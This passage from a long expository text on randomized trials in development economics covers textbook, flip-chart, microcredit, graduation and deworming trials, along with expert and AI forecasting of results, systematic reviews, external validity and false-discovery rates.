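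This is correct but hard to act on, because researchers can calculate a trial's variance from its own data but seldom know the bias of an observational study, as Ravallion acknowledges. After their experience with growth regressions, economists had good reason to pay more for a method whose error they could estimate.

Merit doesn't explain the timing of economists' adoption of trials. Trials had the same statistical advantages in the 1970s, yet the first wave died out. De Souza Leão and Eyal compared 60 experiments from that wave with 63 trials from J-PAL's library. Some studies lacked information, so each percentage covers only part of the sample.

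| | First wave | J-PAL trials |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who were academic economists | 0% | 80% |
| Partners that were national or local governments | 28% | 20% |
| Partners that were companies | 0% | 39% |
| Funders that were the US aid agency or the Population Council, a family-planning non-profit | 37% | 5% |
| Programme lasted a month or less | 5% | 53% |
| Programme lasted a year or more | 63% | 39% |

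They argue that the later researchers met less resistance to lotteries because private foundations and charities do not answer to voters, and because few people mind missing a two-hour workshop. In El Salvador in the early 1970s, by contrast, administrators wanted to introduce a major school reform as a package. The randomization failed, and the researchers had to use a weaker design.

The comparison has a selection problem of its own. J-PAL is a network of academics, mostly economists, so its library was bound to show economists in charge. The theory also depends on researchers escaping from governments, but the share of government partners fell only from 28% to 20%. PROGRESA fits the theory badly too, because it was a national programme and its control villages waited about 18 months. Banerjee and colleagues also list later trials with governments, including tests of new payment systems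 in India's public-works programme that covered millions of workers. Researchers could therefore sometimes overcome political resistance without running smaller trials. Still, the funders and partners changed between the two waves while the basic statistics did not, so the theory explains the timing much better than the method's merit does.

Donovan (2018), in *The rise of the randomistas*, looks at what donors wanted. In 2000 a commission of the US Congress found that the World Bank reviewed only 5–10% of its projects within three to five years. Donors were under pressure to show results, and after 2008 they also had to defend tighter budgets. Economists were well placed to offer them a solution because by 1991, 80% of senior staff in the Bank's policy, research and external affairs departments had trained in economics or finance. Their prominence at the Bank helps explain why donors turned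 to economists when they wanted something better, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same institution, with the same kind of staff, was still using the financing-gap formula in the 1990s.

The method's merits also mattered. De Souza Leão and Eyal think that the private donors could have allied themselves with a different group of experts, but that those experts would have run randomized trials too. They attribute much of the appeal to a trial's explicit rules, which make it less dependent on an expert's judgement. That was a real advantage for a donor who had watched experts disagree about aid for decades.

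## What did the trials show about programmes that experts favoured?

### Textbooks in Kenya

Experts disagreed about most kinds of school spending, but nearly all favoured textbooks. Even economists who doubted that more money would improve badly run schools thought textbooks would raise the scores of pupils who had hardly any books. *Many Children Left Behind?* (Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin, 2007) lists the evidence for this view, including a 1994 review that found significant benefits in 19 of 26 studies. Most of this research compared pupils or schools that already had books with others that didn't.

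The Kenyan trial covered 100 schools in two rural districts. Local education officials had picked the schools because they seemed to need help. The researchers listed them alphabetically within each area and put every fourth one in the first group. A school's place in the alphabet probably has little to do with its pupils' abilities, although this method isn't strictly a lottery. In early 1996 the 25 schools in that group got the official government textbooks. Counting books that parents had bought, they then had 0.74 textbooks per pupil in the grades and subjects covered, compared with 0.19 in the other schools.

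After a year, pupils in the textbook schools scored only 0.02 standard deviations higher on average. The standard error was 0.086, so this comparison could have missed a real effect of nearly 0.2. The researchers therefore also compared subjects within schools, since each grade had received books in only some subjects. If books in one subject don't affect scores in another, this more precise comparison rules out an average gain of 0.07 or more. The four studies that a 1988 review examined in detail had estimated gains of 0.06, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36.

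Some pupils did benefit, as the researchers found when they divided the sample by pupils' scores before the trial.

| Pupils, by earlier score | Effect of textbooks after one year (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −0.05 |
| Second fifth | −0.02 |
| Middle fifth | 0.03 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.14 |
| Highest fifth | 0.22 |

Only the last figure is statistically significant at the 5% level. The likely explanation is that most pupils found the books too hard. The books were in English, which was almost every pupil's third language. When researchers visited half the schools and asked the middle-ranked pupil in each class to read from the textbook, 16% of those in grade 3 and 28% of those in grade 4 could do it.

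This split by Glewwe and colleagues was exploratory, so the pattern could be due to chance. But when another 25 schools received cash grants and spent 43% of the money on textbooks, again only the top fifth of pupils clearly gained. The two comparisons shared some control schools, so they are not fully independent.

Textbooks may still work well elsewhere. In the early trial in Nicaragua, pupils whose classes got mathematics workbooks scored a third of a standard deviation higher than the control group. The Kenyan result mainly led the researchers to focus on pupils who had fallen behind. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer later found that weaker Kenyan pupils learned more in classes grouped by earlier scores. Despite the Kenyan result, when the World Bank increased its loans to Kenya after President Daniel arap Moi left office in 2002, one of the first still paid for a massive supply of textbooks.

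### Flip charts

Saying that Kenya was unusual can't defend the older studies' results for flip charts, the large spiral-bound pictures that teachers use in front of a class. *Retrospective vs. prospective analyses of school inputs* (Glewwe, Kremer and colleagues, 2004) estimated the charts' effect in the same two Kenyan districts both by comparing schools that already had different numbers of charts and by running a trial.

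| | Existing differences between schools | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 79 | 178, of which 89 got charts |
| Effect of a set of charts (standard deviations) | 0.20 | −0.006 |
| Standard error | 0.06 | 0.048 |

The first estimate controlled for textbooks, desks, blackboards, leaking roofs and teachers' training. These controls hardly changed it, which would normally be a reason to trust it. The researchers concluded that schools with charts probably had other, unmeasured advantages, such as a good headteacher. A donor who trusted the first estimate would have thought charts about 20 times as cost-effective as textbooks.

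Asking the teachers would not have shown whether the charts worked. The researchers interviewed 82 teachers in schools that got charts. Of these, 91% said they had used the charts and 92% said they found them helpful. Most could also explain which charts were best, so they probably had used them.

The non-randomized evidence did contain warnings, though. Its statistical significance depended on one school with excellent scores and 15 charts. If that school had owned only five charts, the estimate would have been 0.18 with a standard error of 0.16, which is compatible with no effect. When Glewwe and colleagues compared subjects that used charts with subjects that didn't, within the same schools, the estimate fell to about 0.05. The trial can't rule out an effect that small. A careful analyst could therefore have avoided most of the error without a trial, but only by distrusting the simpler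 and more exciting result.

### Microcredit

Microcredit means small loans to poor people, usually without collateral and often to groups of women who guarantee one another's repayments. Its supporters made large claims for it. Muhammad Yunus, who founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, said that 5% of its borrowers escaped poverty every year. The United Nations declared 2005 the International Year of Microcredit, and Yunus and the bank shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006.

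In the best-known supporting study, Mark Pitt and Shahidur Khandker estimated in 1998 that every 100 taka lent to women in Bangladesh raised their households' yearly spending by 18 taka. Jonathan Morduch challenged the estimate the same year. He and David Roodman later found that the benefit disappeared when they dropped a few extreme observations from the data.

The first results from randomized trials came out in 2009, and in January 2015 an economics journal published six trials together.

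| Country | Who could borrow | Businesses | Household income or consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Applicants whom a lender had narrowly rejected | More self-employment and larger stocks of goods, perhaps higher profits | No rise in income, lower consumption |
| Ethiopia | People in rural areas | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| India | Women in poor neighbourhoods of Hyderabad | More investment, higher profits in existing businesses | No significant rise in consumption |
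| Mexico | Women in communities new to the lender | Some businesses grew, no clear rise in profits | No clear effect |
| Mongolia | Women in rural villages | More women ran a business if offered group loans | More food consumption, no rise in income |
| Morocco | People in remote villages | More investment and profit among likely borrowers | No rise, because casual wage income fell |

In their introduction to the six papers, Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman called the effects "modestly positive, but not transformative". The trials also provided little evidence for critics' view that microcredit generally trapped people in debt, even though the Mexican lender charged about 110% interest a year.

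The trials also showed that demand for the loans was low. In the four countries where lenders offered them to whole communities, between 13% and 31% of eligible people borrowed, well below the lenders' forecasts. In Hyderabad, the lender's arrival raised the share of households with microcredit by only 8.4 percentage points, because rivals were lending there too.

Low take-up makes it hard to measure what a loan does for a borrower. If microcredit had raised the consumption of Hyderabad's extra borrowers by 10%, average consumption in the neighbourhoods with the new lender would have been only 0.84% higher. A trial of about a hundred neighbourhoods can't detect a difference that small. The results are strong evidence that microcredit did not transform poor communities, but weaker evidence about the minority who borrowed. The Bosnian trial is more informative about borrowers because everyone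 in it had applied for a loan, and it also found no rise in household income. Later researchers pooled the six trials to get a more precise answer.

Economists then studied how lenders could improve the loans. In Kolkata, Erica Field and colleagues gave some borrowers two months before their first repayment, while the standard contract required repayments to start almost at once. The borrowers who got the extra time invested more in their businesses and made higher profits years later, but more of them defaulted. A lender that wants nearly every loan repaid may therefore have to accept less growth in its borrowers' businesses.

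### A big push for one household

Graduation programmes try to lift people out of extreme poverty by giving them several kinds of help at once. BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity, designed the first one. A family chooses an asset, such as goats, chickens or stock for a small shop, and learns how to manage it. Field workers visit regularly for up to two years. The family usually also gets food or cash for some months, so that it doesn't have to eat or sell the animals. It often gets a savings account and health education too.

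In *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015) call this a "big push" that might free families from a poverty trap. They tested it on 10,495 households in six countries. When the programme ended, about two years after the families got their assets, consumption per person was $4.55 a month higher than the control group's $78.80, in dollars adjusted for local prices. This gain of between 5% and 6% was about as large a year later. The programme failed most clearly in Honduras, where most families had chosen chickens and many of the birds died of disease.

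The programme was expensive, so its value depends on how long the gains last. The table gives amounts per household, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Country | Cost | Benefits in the first three years | Total benefits if the third-year gain lasts for ever | Yearly decline at which benefits just cover costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 4,200 | 1,400 | 10,800 | 10.3% |
| Ghana | 5,400 | 900 | 7,200 | 1.8% |
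| Honduras | 3,100 | −100 | −6,100 | none |
| India | 1,500 | 900 | 6,300 | 31.1% |
| Pakistan | 6,000 | 1,700 | 10,700 | 5.0% |
| Peru | 5,700 | 1,000 | 8,400 | 2.6% |

Banerjee and colleagues report that benefits exceeded costs in five of the six countries, but they assume that the gains last for ever. The programme had not paid for itself within three years in any country. In Ghana, its costs would exceed its benefits if the gains shrank by 2% a year.

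Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2021), in *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, found that the gains in India grew for seven years and were still there after ten, partly because more people had moved to better-paid wage work. Ethiopia had the strongest results at three years, but Barker, Karlan, Udry and Wright found that the effects had faded after seven. The three-year results therefore didn't show where the gains would last.

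These trials also provide evidence on the big push theory. The six-country study tested only the whole package, but in Ghana some families got just the asset and others just the savings account. Neither produced gains similar to those from the whole package, which suggests that the parts work better together. In Bangladesh, Clare Balboni and colleagues followed 6,000 very poor households for 11 years in a trial where BRAC gave out cows. Families whose assets were above a certain level after the gift kept adding to them, while families below it tended to slip back. Rosenstein-Rodan had proposed a similar threshold for whole economies in 1957.

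But Rosenstein-Rodan's factories support one another through their workers' spending, whereas a graduation programme relies on one family's goats, training and savings supporting one another. In three of the six countries, Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether the programme affected neighbours outside it, and found no substantial effect. We can therefore learn little from their results about whether a push would work for a whole economy, because the case for that kind of push depends on effects on other people.

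### How well do experts predict trials?

These programmes differed in how well they worked and in how well experts had judged them. The Kenyan textbook programme did not help most pupils. The experts who expected it to succeed had relied on many studies that probably shared the same selection bias, so the agreement among those studies was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Microcredit gave some people a useful loan, and it disappointed mainly because its promoters had promised an escape from poverty. Some economists had doubted that promise for a decade. BRAC's staff were largely right about graduation programmes before the trials began.

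These few cases can't show how often experts are wrong. Writers retell the textbook story because the result was surprising, and they would seldom retell a trial that confirmed what everyone thought. Deworming and contract teachers, two other subjects of Kenyan trials, are well known partly because the reported gains were so large for the money. A fair test needs forecasts recorded before the results came out, for many trials that were not chosen for their surprising results.

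Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran an early test of expert forecasts. About 10,000 people recruited online pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, under different payments and psychological incentives. Before seeing the results, 208 academic experts predicted how hard people would work under 15 of these incentives. The correlation between their average forecast and the results was 0.77. Senior academics did no better than junior ones, and people recruited online did as well as the experts when judged only on how they ranked the incentives. Pressing keys is much simpler than teaching children to read, so experts may be less accurate about development programmes.

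DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt then set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their own studies' results. BITSS, the research-transparency group in Berkeley that supports the platform, explains in *Forecasting Social Science Results* that policymakers often relied on expert forecasts although nobody had a standard way of collecting them. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024. These had attracted 53,298 forecasts, and 66 had results.

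People overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite a good guide to which effects would be larger. For example, if forecasters expect three programmes to raise scores by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and the true effects are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, they have ranked the programmes perfectly, but a donor who believes them will pay for one that does nothing. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts to correct for this optimism and giving more weight to people with a good record.

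Expertise did little to improve forecasts. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but specialists in a field were no better at predicting the results of studies in it. People who were more confident tended to be less accurate. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports that forecasters were far too optimistic about a technology programme that had no detectable effect. Telling some of them about a pilot hardly changed their forecasts. Self-described experts were especially reluctant to accept new information that the programme didn't work.

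The platform's 100 projects are a better sample than a few famous trials, though not a random one. Researchers decide whether to post a study, and they may be more likely to collect forecasts when they expect a surprise. Many of the projects are also not about poor countries. Still, the evidence suggests that when experts are wrong, they usually overestimate how much a programme will help, and that mistakes as large as the one about Kenyan textbooks may be fairly rare.

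### Forecasts by AI models

AI models can now make such forecasts too. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested a model on 276 experiments from the economics literature, and it predicted the outcomes with 78% accuracy. It did worse on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. The experiments had already been published, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

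Vivalt (2026) dealt with this in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* by using only studies whose results came out after a model's training data ended. She gave the models, which had no internet access, each study's registration or pre-analysis plan and asked them to forecast the size of each effect, with a range. The newest model she tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 results from 21 papers.

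| Method | Median error (standard deviations) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| Always predict no effect | not reported | 0.040 |

The model's mean squared error is about 40% lower than the error from always predicting the average effect. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models that Vivalt tested, the range that should contain the true result 80% of the time did so in 75% to 83% of cases, and wider ranges went with larger errors.

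She did not ask human experts the same questions, so her results don't show whether the models forecast better than experts. The studies cover economics in general, and nearly all had detailed plans, which may make them easier to predict. Any forecaster depends on existing evidence. A model trained only on the research on textbooks that existed in 1995 would probably have predicted large gains in Kenya, for the same reason the experts did. Today's models can learn from thousands of trials, including the disappointing ones.

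Vivalt suggests that researchers concentrate on questions where the AI forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a decision. This would save money, since a forecast costs almost nothing compared with a trial. But a donor who followed a similar rule in 1995, using experts' forecasts, might well have skipped the textbook trial, because nearly everyone was confident of the answer. Donors could guard against such mistakes by also testing a few programmes chosen at random from those with confident forecasts.

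## What do systematic reviews add, and do results carry over?

The early research on textbooks showed that having many studies is little help unless somebody also checks their quality. A *systematic review* summarizes all the studies on a question, using rules set beforehand to find and judge them, which makes it harder for reviewers to pick the studies they like.

### The steps of a review

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether free school meals raise attendance. The reviewers first specify which children to include, what counts as a school meal, what the alternative is and how to measure attendance. They then publish a protocol, the equivalent of a trial's pre-analysis plan. Next they search several databases and look for working papers and agency reports, since journals may prefer striking results. Two people usually check each study independently against the protocol's rules for inclusion.

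The reviewers judge the risk of bias in every study they keep. For example, they ask whether the schools that got meals were really chosen at random, and whether many pupils dropped out of the data. They then combine the results in a statistical average, called a meta-analysis, or summarize them in words if the studies are too different to average.

A review is only as reliable as the studies in it. *A Historical Review of Risk of Bias Assessment Tools for Randomized Controlled Trials* (Pacheco and Riera, 2026) describes how the tools for judging trials grew over six decades from informal five-item checklists into structured procedures. Some trials may have invented data, which is a worse problem than bias. The checklist in Kirkham's *INSPECT-SR Guidance* has reviewers of medical trials ask whether a journal has retracted the study, whether the researchers could plausibly have recruited so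 many people, and whether they copied text or tables from elsewhere.

Three organizations do much of this work. Cochrane, founded in 1993, reviews research on health care. The Campbell Collaboration, founded in 2000, does the same for social policy, including education and crime. 3ie, which grew out of the evaluation-gap report, funds reviews as well as trials and publishes maps showing which development questions have many studies and which have none.

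Reviewers can't include results that nobody has released. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) followed up 317 studies that economists had entered in the American Economic Association's registry between 2015 and 2017. The studies covered 5,057 registered hypotheses, and eight to nine years later only 42% of these had a publicly available result. Contacting the researchers raised that share by about six percentage points.

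Of the available results, 64% were null, and Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found little sign that null results were more likely to be missing than others. If so, missing results make reviews less precise without making them much too optimistic. The usual fear is that researchers hide their failures, which would make a review's average too high.

### Pooling results from several places

Reviewers who average several trials have to decide whether the trials all measure the same effect. School meals may do more in a hungry district than in a well-fed one. A *hierarchical model* allows for this with two equations:

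true effect at a site = average effect across sites + that site's own difference

estimate at a site = true effect at that site + sampling error

Each site's true effect is a draw from a common distribution. A bigger trial reduces sampling error but not the spread of true effects between sites.

Suppose three trials of a reading programme estimate gains of 2, 3 and 7 points on a test, with standard errors of 1, 2 and 2. If the true effect were the same everywhere, the best average would weight each trial by 1 divided by its squared standard error. That gives weights of 1, ¼ and ¼, and an average of 3 points.

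To see whether one effect fits all three sites, divide each trial's squared distance from 3 by its squared standard error and add up the results:

1²/1² + 0²/2² + 4²/2² = 5

If the three trials shared one true effect, this sum would be 2 on average. It is 3 higher, which suggests that the true effects differ. A standard formula estimates the variance between sites by dividing this excess by a number that depends on the weights, here 0.75. The result is 4, so the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 2 points. Adding 4 to each trial's own variance makes the weights more equal.

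| Trial | Estimate | Standard error | Weight with one common effect | Weight if effects differ | Revised estimate for the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 67% | 44% | 2.3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 17% | 28% | 3.3 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 17% | 28% | 5.3 |

The new average is 3.7 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The last column shows each site's estimate after the model moves it towards that average. The model moves less precise estimates further. Site C's estimate of 7 points was probably partly luck, so the model lowers it to 5.3.

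A fourth district considering the programme needs to predict the effect in its own schools, not the average effect. Combining the spread between sites with the error in the average gives that prediction a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points. The 95% range for the district runs from about −1 to 9, with a 7% chance that the programme would lower scores there. A programme that works on average can therefore still be a risk for a new district. Three trials also give only a rough estimate of the spread. Even if the true effect were the same everywhere, the sum above would reach 5 or more about 8% of the time.

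Rachael Meager's *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2019) used a model of this kind to pool the six microcredit trials with an earlier one from the Philippines. The average effects on household businesses and consumption were unlikely to be transformative and may have been negligible. About 60% of the variation between the trials' estimates was sampling error, so most of the apparent differences in how well microcredit worked across countries could be noise.

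An average can also hide people who gain or lose a lot. In *Aggregating Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022), Meager estimated microcredit's effect across the whole range of household profits. Between the 5th and 75th percentiles, the effect was precisely estimated at zero. At the top it may have been large, especially among households that already had some business experience, but those estimates were very uncertain and varied more between countries. Pooling the studies made the disappointing average more certain and narrowed down who might benefit.

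### Will the programme work somewhere else?

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds in other places, at other times, at other scales, or when someone else runs the programme. Microcredit may be an easy case for generalizing, since its average effects were small everywhere. Eva Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020) covered a much wider sample, with results from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. It found that the effects of the same type of programme differed a great deal from study to study.

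Mother Jones' *Most Studies of Social Interventions Are Pretty Worthless* (2018) repeats the writer Robert Wiblin's summary of Vivalt's work, which is that a typical result differs from the average of earlier similar studies by almost 100%. If earlier trials of a programme had found an average gain of 4 points, the next one might easily find 0 or 8. Some of this scatter is sampling error, and Vivalt could explain part of the rest by differences between the studies, so the headline goes too far. Governments' own programmes, for instance, had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even in trials of the same size.

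Such differences matter because a government can often choose between a non-randomized study of its own country and a randomized trial from abroad. Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur compared the two on microcredit, migration and education in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (2015), and found that the local study usually came closer to the truth.

This can happen with the reading programme. Suppose a ministry's own study has a standard error of 1 point and a bias of 2 points, so its mean squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. A foreign trial with the same standard error has no bias, but it measures the effect in another country. The difference between two sites' true effects has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, so the foreign trial's mean squared error as an estimate of the effect at home is 8 + 1 = 9.

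The result depends on the size of the bias. In the flip-chart study in Kenya, the bias was about 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. With a bias of 3, the local study's error rises to 10, and the foreign trial is slightly better. If the ministry knew the average result of many foreign trials instead of just one, the error would fall to 4, the variance between sites, which is lower than for either single study. Pritchett and Sandefur's warning therefore applies most strongly to a government that copies one famous trial.

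The choice of trial sites matters too. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) began with a trial in Bangladesh in which help with mobile banking led migrant workers to send more money home and reduced rural poverty. They then studied where to run further trials to help decide on the same programme for hundreds of migration routes in South Asia. In their model, one more trial on a randomly chosen route could be almost worthless, and trials on the most promising routes could even do harm if officials assumed that the results held everywhere. The most useful sites were fairly typical ones where it was unclear beforehand whether the programme would be worthwhile. Researchers who want to show that an idea can work have reason to choose the most promising sites instead.

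### The same teachers under two employers

Kenya provides the clearest example of a result that did not hold when a different organization ran the program. In a trial with a charity in western Kenya, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. These teachers were paid much less than civil servants and could lose their jobs for poor work. The Kenyan government then planned to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide.

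Tessa Bold and colleagues tested the plan while the government was carrying it out (*Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, 2018). They split 192 schools from across the country into thirds by lottery. One third got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, one third got one through the education ministry, and the rest got none. Test scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the World Vision schools but did not rise in the ministry schools.

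Both groups of schools were in the same districts and used identical contracts, so neither local conditions nor the contracts themselves can explain the gap. Differences in the teachers' backgrounds couldn't explain much of it either. The ministry's programme had more delays. The teachers' union also fought the reform and pressed the government to give the contract teachers permanent jobs, and teachers who expect a permanent job soon have less reason to fear losing a temporary one.

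The original trial correctly measured the effect of a charity's programme in one region. A review that averaged ten more charity-run trials would have given a more precise estimate of the programme's effect when charities ran it. The ministry needed to know the effect when the government ran it, and predicting that required a test of the government-run programme.

### The dispute over deworming

Parasitic worms infect hundreds of millions of children, and the pills that kill them cost well under a dollar. In *Worms* (2004), Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported a trial in 75 Kenyan schools, split into three groups that started treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001. Treatment cut absence by about a quarter, but test scores did not improve. Miguel and Kremer also found less infection among untreated pupils and in nearby schools.

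That last finding raised doubts about older medical trials. Worm eggs spread through soil, so treating some children protects their classmates. If researchers give pills to half of each class, the other half also benefits and the comparison understates the effect. Miguel and Kremer treated whole schools, which avoided this problem within each school.

In 2015 epidemiologists from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published two re-analyses that 3ie had commissioned. In the first, Alexander Aiken and colleagues reran the original calculations and found mistakes, including a programming error that left out some neighbouring schools. After the corrections, the effect on attendance in treated schools remained, but the evidence of benefits several kilometres away largely disappeared. In the second, Calum Davey and colleagues analysed the data as epidemiologists usually would, including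 by looking at each year separately. They judged the evidence on attendance weak and at risk of bias.

Miguel, Kremer and their co-author Joan Hamory Hicks accepted the coding errors but rejected the second analysis. They argued that dividing the data by year reduced statistical power, and that the attendance result held under nearly every other reasonable choice. By then the two sides mostly agreed about the arithmetic but disagreed about which comparisons a fair analyst would make. A pre-analysis plan might have prevented that dispute.

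The same summer, Cochrane updated its review of mass deworming. David Taylor-Robinson and colleagues combined 45 trials and concluded that there was substantial evidence of no benefit for average nutrition, school performance or survival. Treating children known to be infected did raise their weight by 0.75 kg. But mass programmes treat everyone, and if a fifth of the children are infected, a gain of 0.75 kg for each of them is an average gain of 0.15 kg. Kevin Croke and colleagues, including Miguel and Kremer, argued in 2016 that the Cochrane analysis was too small to detect an average gain of that size. They added trials that the Cochrane team had left out, recovered missing standard errors from other published figures, and found an average gain of 0.13 kg, which may be enough to justify mass treatment because the pills are so cheap.

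The Kenyan researchers also kept following their pupils. In *Twenty-Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* (2021), Hamory and colleagues reported that pupils who got two to three more years of treatment later spent 14% more and earned 13% more per hour. If that is right, deworming is one of the best investments anyone has measured.

Sceptics can reasonably find it strange that deworming would raise earnings twenty years later when it has little visible effect on weight and none on test scores. But supporters are also right that few other deworming trials have followed children into adulthood, so the Cochrane average is barely relevant to long-run effects. The long-run evidence comes mainly from one set of 75 schools where more than 90% of pupils had worms, so we can infer little from it about districts where a fifth do. A second long follow-up in a place with fewer infections would help more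 than another re-analysis of the first.

### Why reviews of education disagree

In *What Really Works to Improve Learning in Developing Countries?*, David Evans and Anna Popova (2016) compared six reviews of school programmes, all published within about two years. Unlike the deworming reviews, these differed in what they covered, and their top recommendations ranged from computers to information about school quality to basic equipment such as desks.

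Most of the disagreement arose because the teams included different studies. The six reviews covered 227 studies of learning in total, but most of these appeared in only one review. Some teams accepted only randomized trials, while others also accepted non-randomized studies, and they searched different years and sources. A top recommendation often depended on a few studies, sometimes ones the other teams had never considered.

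Broad categories also caused problems. A reviewer may group a programme that hands out laptops with one that adapts exercises to each child because both use computers, but their average effect describes neither. When Evans and Popova used narrower categories, the reviews agreed more. The reviews supported teaching matched to what pupils already know, repeated training for teachers tied to a particular method, and holding teachers accountable through contracts or performance pay. The support for matched teaching also fits the Kenyan textbook trial, in which only the strongest pupils could use the books. But the accountability category includes the contract teachers who achieved nothing under the ministry, so agreement among reviewers does not show who can run a programme successfully.

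A protocol would not have prevented these disagreements, because a team can choose narrow rules and follow them faithfully. A reader can check how much a review's main conclusion depends on two or three studies, and whether another team's rules would have included them.

### How many significant results are real?

A review inherits the false alarms of its trials. Many people think that if researchers use a 5% threshold, only 5% of their significant results can be false. But the threshold is the chance of a significant result when there is no effect. *P-values* (2016) gives the formula for the share of significant results that are false:

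false share = (1 − r) × 5% / [r × power + (1 − r) × 5%]

Here *r* is the share of tested effects that are real. If researchers test 1,000 programmes of which 300 work, and each trial has a power of 40%, they will detect 120 of the 300. Of the 700 programmes that don't work, 5%, or 35, will look as if they do. So 120 of the 155 significant results, or 77%, are real.

| Share of tested effects that are real | Power | Real results per 1,000 tests | False alarms per 1,000 tests | Significant results that are real |
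|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 120 | 35 | 77% |
| 30% | 80% | 240 | 35 | 87% |
| 10% | 40% | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 25 | 94% |

Low power also makes significant estimates overstate real effects. A trial with a true effect of 0.17 standard deviations and a standard error of 0.1 has a power of about 40%. A positive estimate from this trial is significant only above 0.196, so every significant positive estimate is too high. These estimates average 0.27, more than one and a half times the true effect.

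Statistically significant results are least reliable when they barely pass the significance threshold. In *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution?*, Lang (2023) calculates that if half the tested effects are real and power is 80%, about 6% of all significant results are false, compared with 27% of those that barely pass. He then applies his preferred model to test statistics from leading economics journals and estimates that 41% of significant results are false, excluding the most overwhelming ones, as are 65% of those that barely pass. A result would have to be about 5.5 standard errors from zero for its chance of being false to fall to 5%.

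Lang's sample mixes randomized trials with other methods and covers all of economics. In *(In)Credible Development RCTs*, Chai, Lang and Zhong (2026) have since examined false discovery and low power in development trials specifically.

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate how often a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 would be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeated the study with the same sample size. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.) Their estimates are 34% for randomized trials in economics, 25% for laboratory experiments in economics, and 10% for a group of social-science experiments from two famous journals. Their method predicted the outcomes of 70 actual replications slightly better than betting markets among academics had, but those replications all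 came from laboratory-type research, not from trials in villages or schools.

A 34% chance of replication is different from Lang's 65% false-alarm rate, because a real but modest effect will often miss the threshold the second time. Vu and Faridani estimate that a result at 0.05 in experimental economics has only a 16% chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A failed replication raises that chance to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%. Their samples and assumptions differ from Lang's. Lang's model includes a group of effects that are exactly zero, whereas theirs spreads effects smoothly from tiny to large. A tiny effect is hard to distinguish from none in any trial, so the share of "false" results depends partly on that modelling choice.

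Lang cites an estimate that the median study across economics has a power of 18%. The better-funded development trials seem to do much better. Tian, Coupé and colleagues (2025) used the finished data from 23 studies funded by 3ie to calculate their power, and the average was close to 80%. However, more of the estimates had low power than would be expected if every study had really reached 80%.

Doubling the sample of every randomized trial in top economics journals would raise the share of significant results by only about 7 percentage points, according to *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024). That could be because many of the trials are already large enough, or because many of the effects are too small to detect even with twice as many people.

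Coville and Vivalt (2017), in *How Often Should We Believe Positive Results?*, came to a more reassuring conclusion about development economics. They asked 125 experts what effects they expected from various programmes, and used these expectations in place of the unknown share of real effects in calculations like the one above. They found that the large majority of the studies in their sample were generally credible. But later forecasts showed that experts tend to overestimate effects, and an expert who expects most programmes to work will find most positive results believable. The finding therefore probably overstates the studies' credibility somewhat.

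The registry data put an upper limit on the share of significant results that are false, without relying on experts or a model of effects. If 64% of tested hypotheses give null results, 360 in every 1,000 give significant ones. Even if no effect were real, a 5% threshold would produce 50 false positives per 1,000. At most 50 of the 360, or 14%, can therefore be false, provided that the available results are typical and the researchers did not adjust their analyses to reach significance.

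That ceiling is far below Lang's 41%. One likely reason is that leading journals don't publish a random sample of what economists test. Lang suggests that good journals may favour surprising results, meaning significant ones that are unlikely to be true. A ministry should therefore be more doubtful of an estimate it hears about because a startling trial became famous than of the same estimate found in a registry.

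## Did policy follow the evidence?

A ministry can have a reliable estimate of what a programme does and still ignore it. Economists have studied this problem by running experiments on officials instead of pupils or borrowers.

### What Brazilian mayors did with research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities. In the first, 764 local officials, almost half of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for very young children would raise test scores in their own towns. Each official then got 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn the result of a real trial. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more for trials with large samples, but no more for trials from Jamaica or Colombia than for trials from the United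 States.

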